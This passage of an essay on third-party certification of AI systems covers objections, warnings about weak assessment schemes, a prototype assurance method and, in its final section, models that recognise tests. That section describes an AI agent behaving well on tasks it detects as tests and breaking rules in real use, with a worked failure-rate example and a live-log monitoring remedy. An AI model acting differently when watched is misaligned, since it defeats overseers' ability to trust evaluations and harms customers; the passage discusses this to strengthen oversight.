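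The paper considers the objection that companies can't produce enough evidence, and replies that large developers already run tests and keep incident records that a certifier could check. It also considers the objection that laws are more legitimate than voluntary labels. It agrees that law should set the minimum, and sees certificates as a way to check compliance and reward companies that do better. It notes that Connecticut passed a law in 2026 to try out independent organisations that verify AI systems.

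The third and most serious objection is that buyers may not care, since a voluntary scheme depends on demand. The paper points to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how companies protect customers' data, which became almost compulsory because large customers refused to buy without it. Desai describes an existing service for AI agents, from the accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC, that adds quarterly technical tests to a SOC 2 examination. If big banks demanded something similar from chatbot suppliers, most suppliers would probably comply. But small developers might struggle with the cost, so the amount of testing should depend on how much harm the system could do.

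### Warnings about badly designed schemes

A certificate can also make things worse. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites as an example New York City's hiring-audit law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

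If lawmakers let companies use a certificate as a defence in court, they should limit that defence to harms that the tests covered. Suppose a certifier tested a lender's model for bias by sex but not by disability. Without that limit, a disabled applicant whom the model had wrongly rejected could lose a case because the lender had a certificate.

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it stresses that experts still struggle to build evaluations that measure what they intend, and disagree about which risks matter most. Independence doesn't solve either problem, and even an honest tester will report a meaningless score if the test is invalid.

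Organisations can also ignore a tester's findings, as many auditors have found. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, thinks outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe. The bank should therefore agree before the test which failures will stop a release and who will check the repairs.

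### A prototype for outside assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a method they built and tried out for examining both how an organisation made its system and how the system performs. They wanted it to cover every stage and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, recommend specific improvements and have some evidence that it works.

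The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people it affects. The assessor interviews them with a prepared set of questions, and collects the data, code, models and documents. A table of good practice then helps the assessor to rate both the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Finally, the whole system gets one of four grades:

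1. The assessor didn't have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of basic expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system follows best practice.

The first grade is a particularly good idea. A company that withholds its data can't get a clean report just because the assessor found nothing wrong.

The researchers tried the method on a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people, and on a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven. At the firm, managers had pushed for the tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, and a designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the system wanted to know how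 it affected people but had no way to find out. Testing only the models would not have revealed either problem.

The trials are weak evidence that the method works as a whole. The researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews but not the assessment of outcomes. That level of access seems to warrant the first grade on their own scale. The firm had already abandoned its tool, so the findings came too late to help it. The researchers also interviewed six experts, who mostly thought the method was sound and usable but had seen only a ten-minute presentation. PwC, which sells assurance services, provided part of the funding.

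One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues suggest making such assurance cheaper by focusing on the earliest stage, when a company is deciding whether to build the system. An outsider who asked the document tool's intended users what they needed might have saved the firm the cost of building it. Early assurance can't replace tests of the finished system, though, because a well-planned project can still produce a bad model.

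### Models that recognise a test

Certifying a system means assuming that it will behave in use much as it did in the test. In 2015, investigators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An advanced language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* warns that the most capable models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour, and cites the evaluation organisation METR's view that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough.

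Suppose a tester gives the bank's agent 1,000 tasks. The agent recognises 900 of them as tests and follows every rule. It breaks a rule in five of the other 100. The measured failure rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. But if the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its failure rate with real customers will be 5%. Running 100,000 tasks would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred near 0.5%.

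The lending model is much less exposed to this problem because it only turns numbers into a score and is unlikely to respond to signs of a test unless somebody built or trained it to. Neither a more realistic test environment nor white-box access can reliably rule the problem out for the chatbot and the agent.

The certifier should therefore compare the test results with real use. Each month, it could take a random sample of the agent's live tasks, remove customers' details and check the logs for broken rules. If the agent broke a rule in 0.5% of test tasks but 3% of similar live ones, the certificate would no longer describe the system customers were using. The certifier would need a contract that let it see those logs after certification and withdraw the certificate without the bank's consent.
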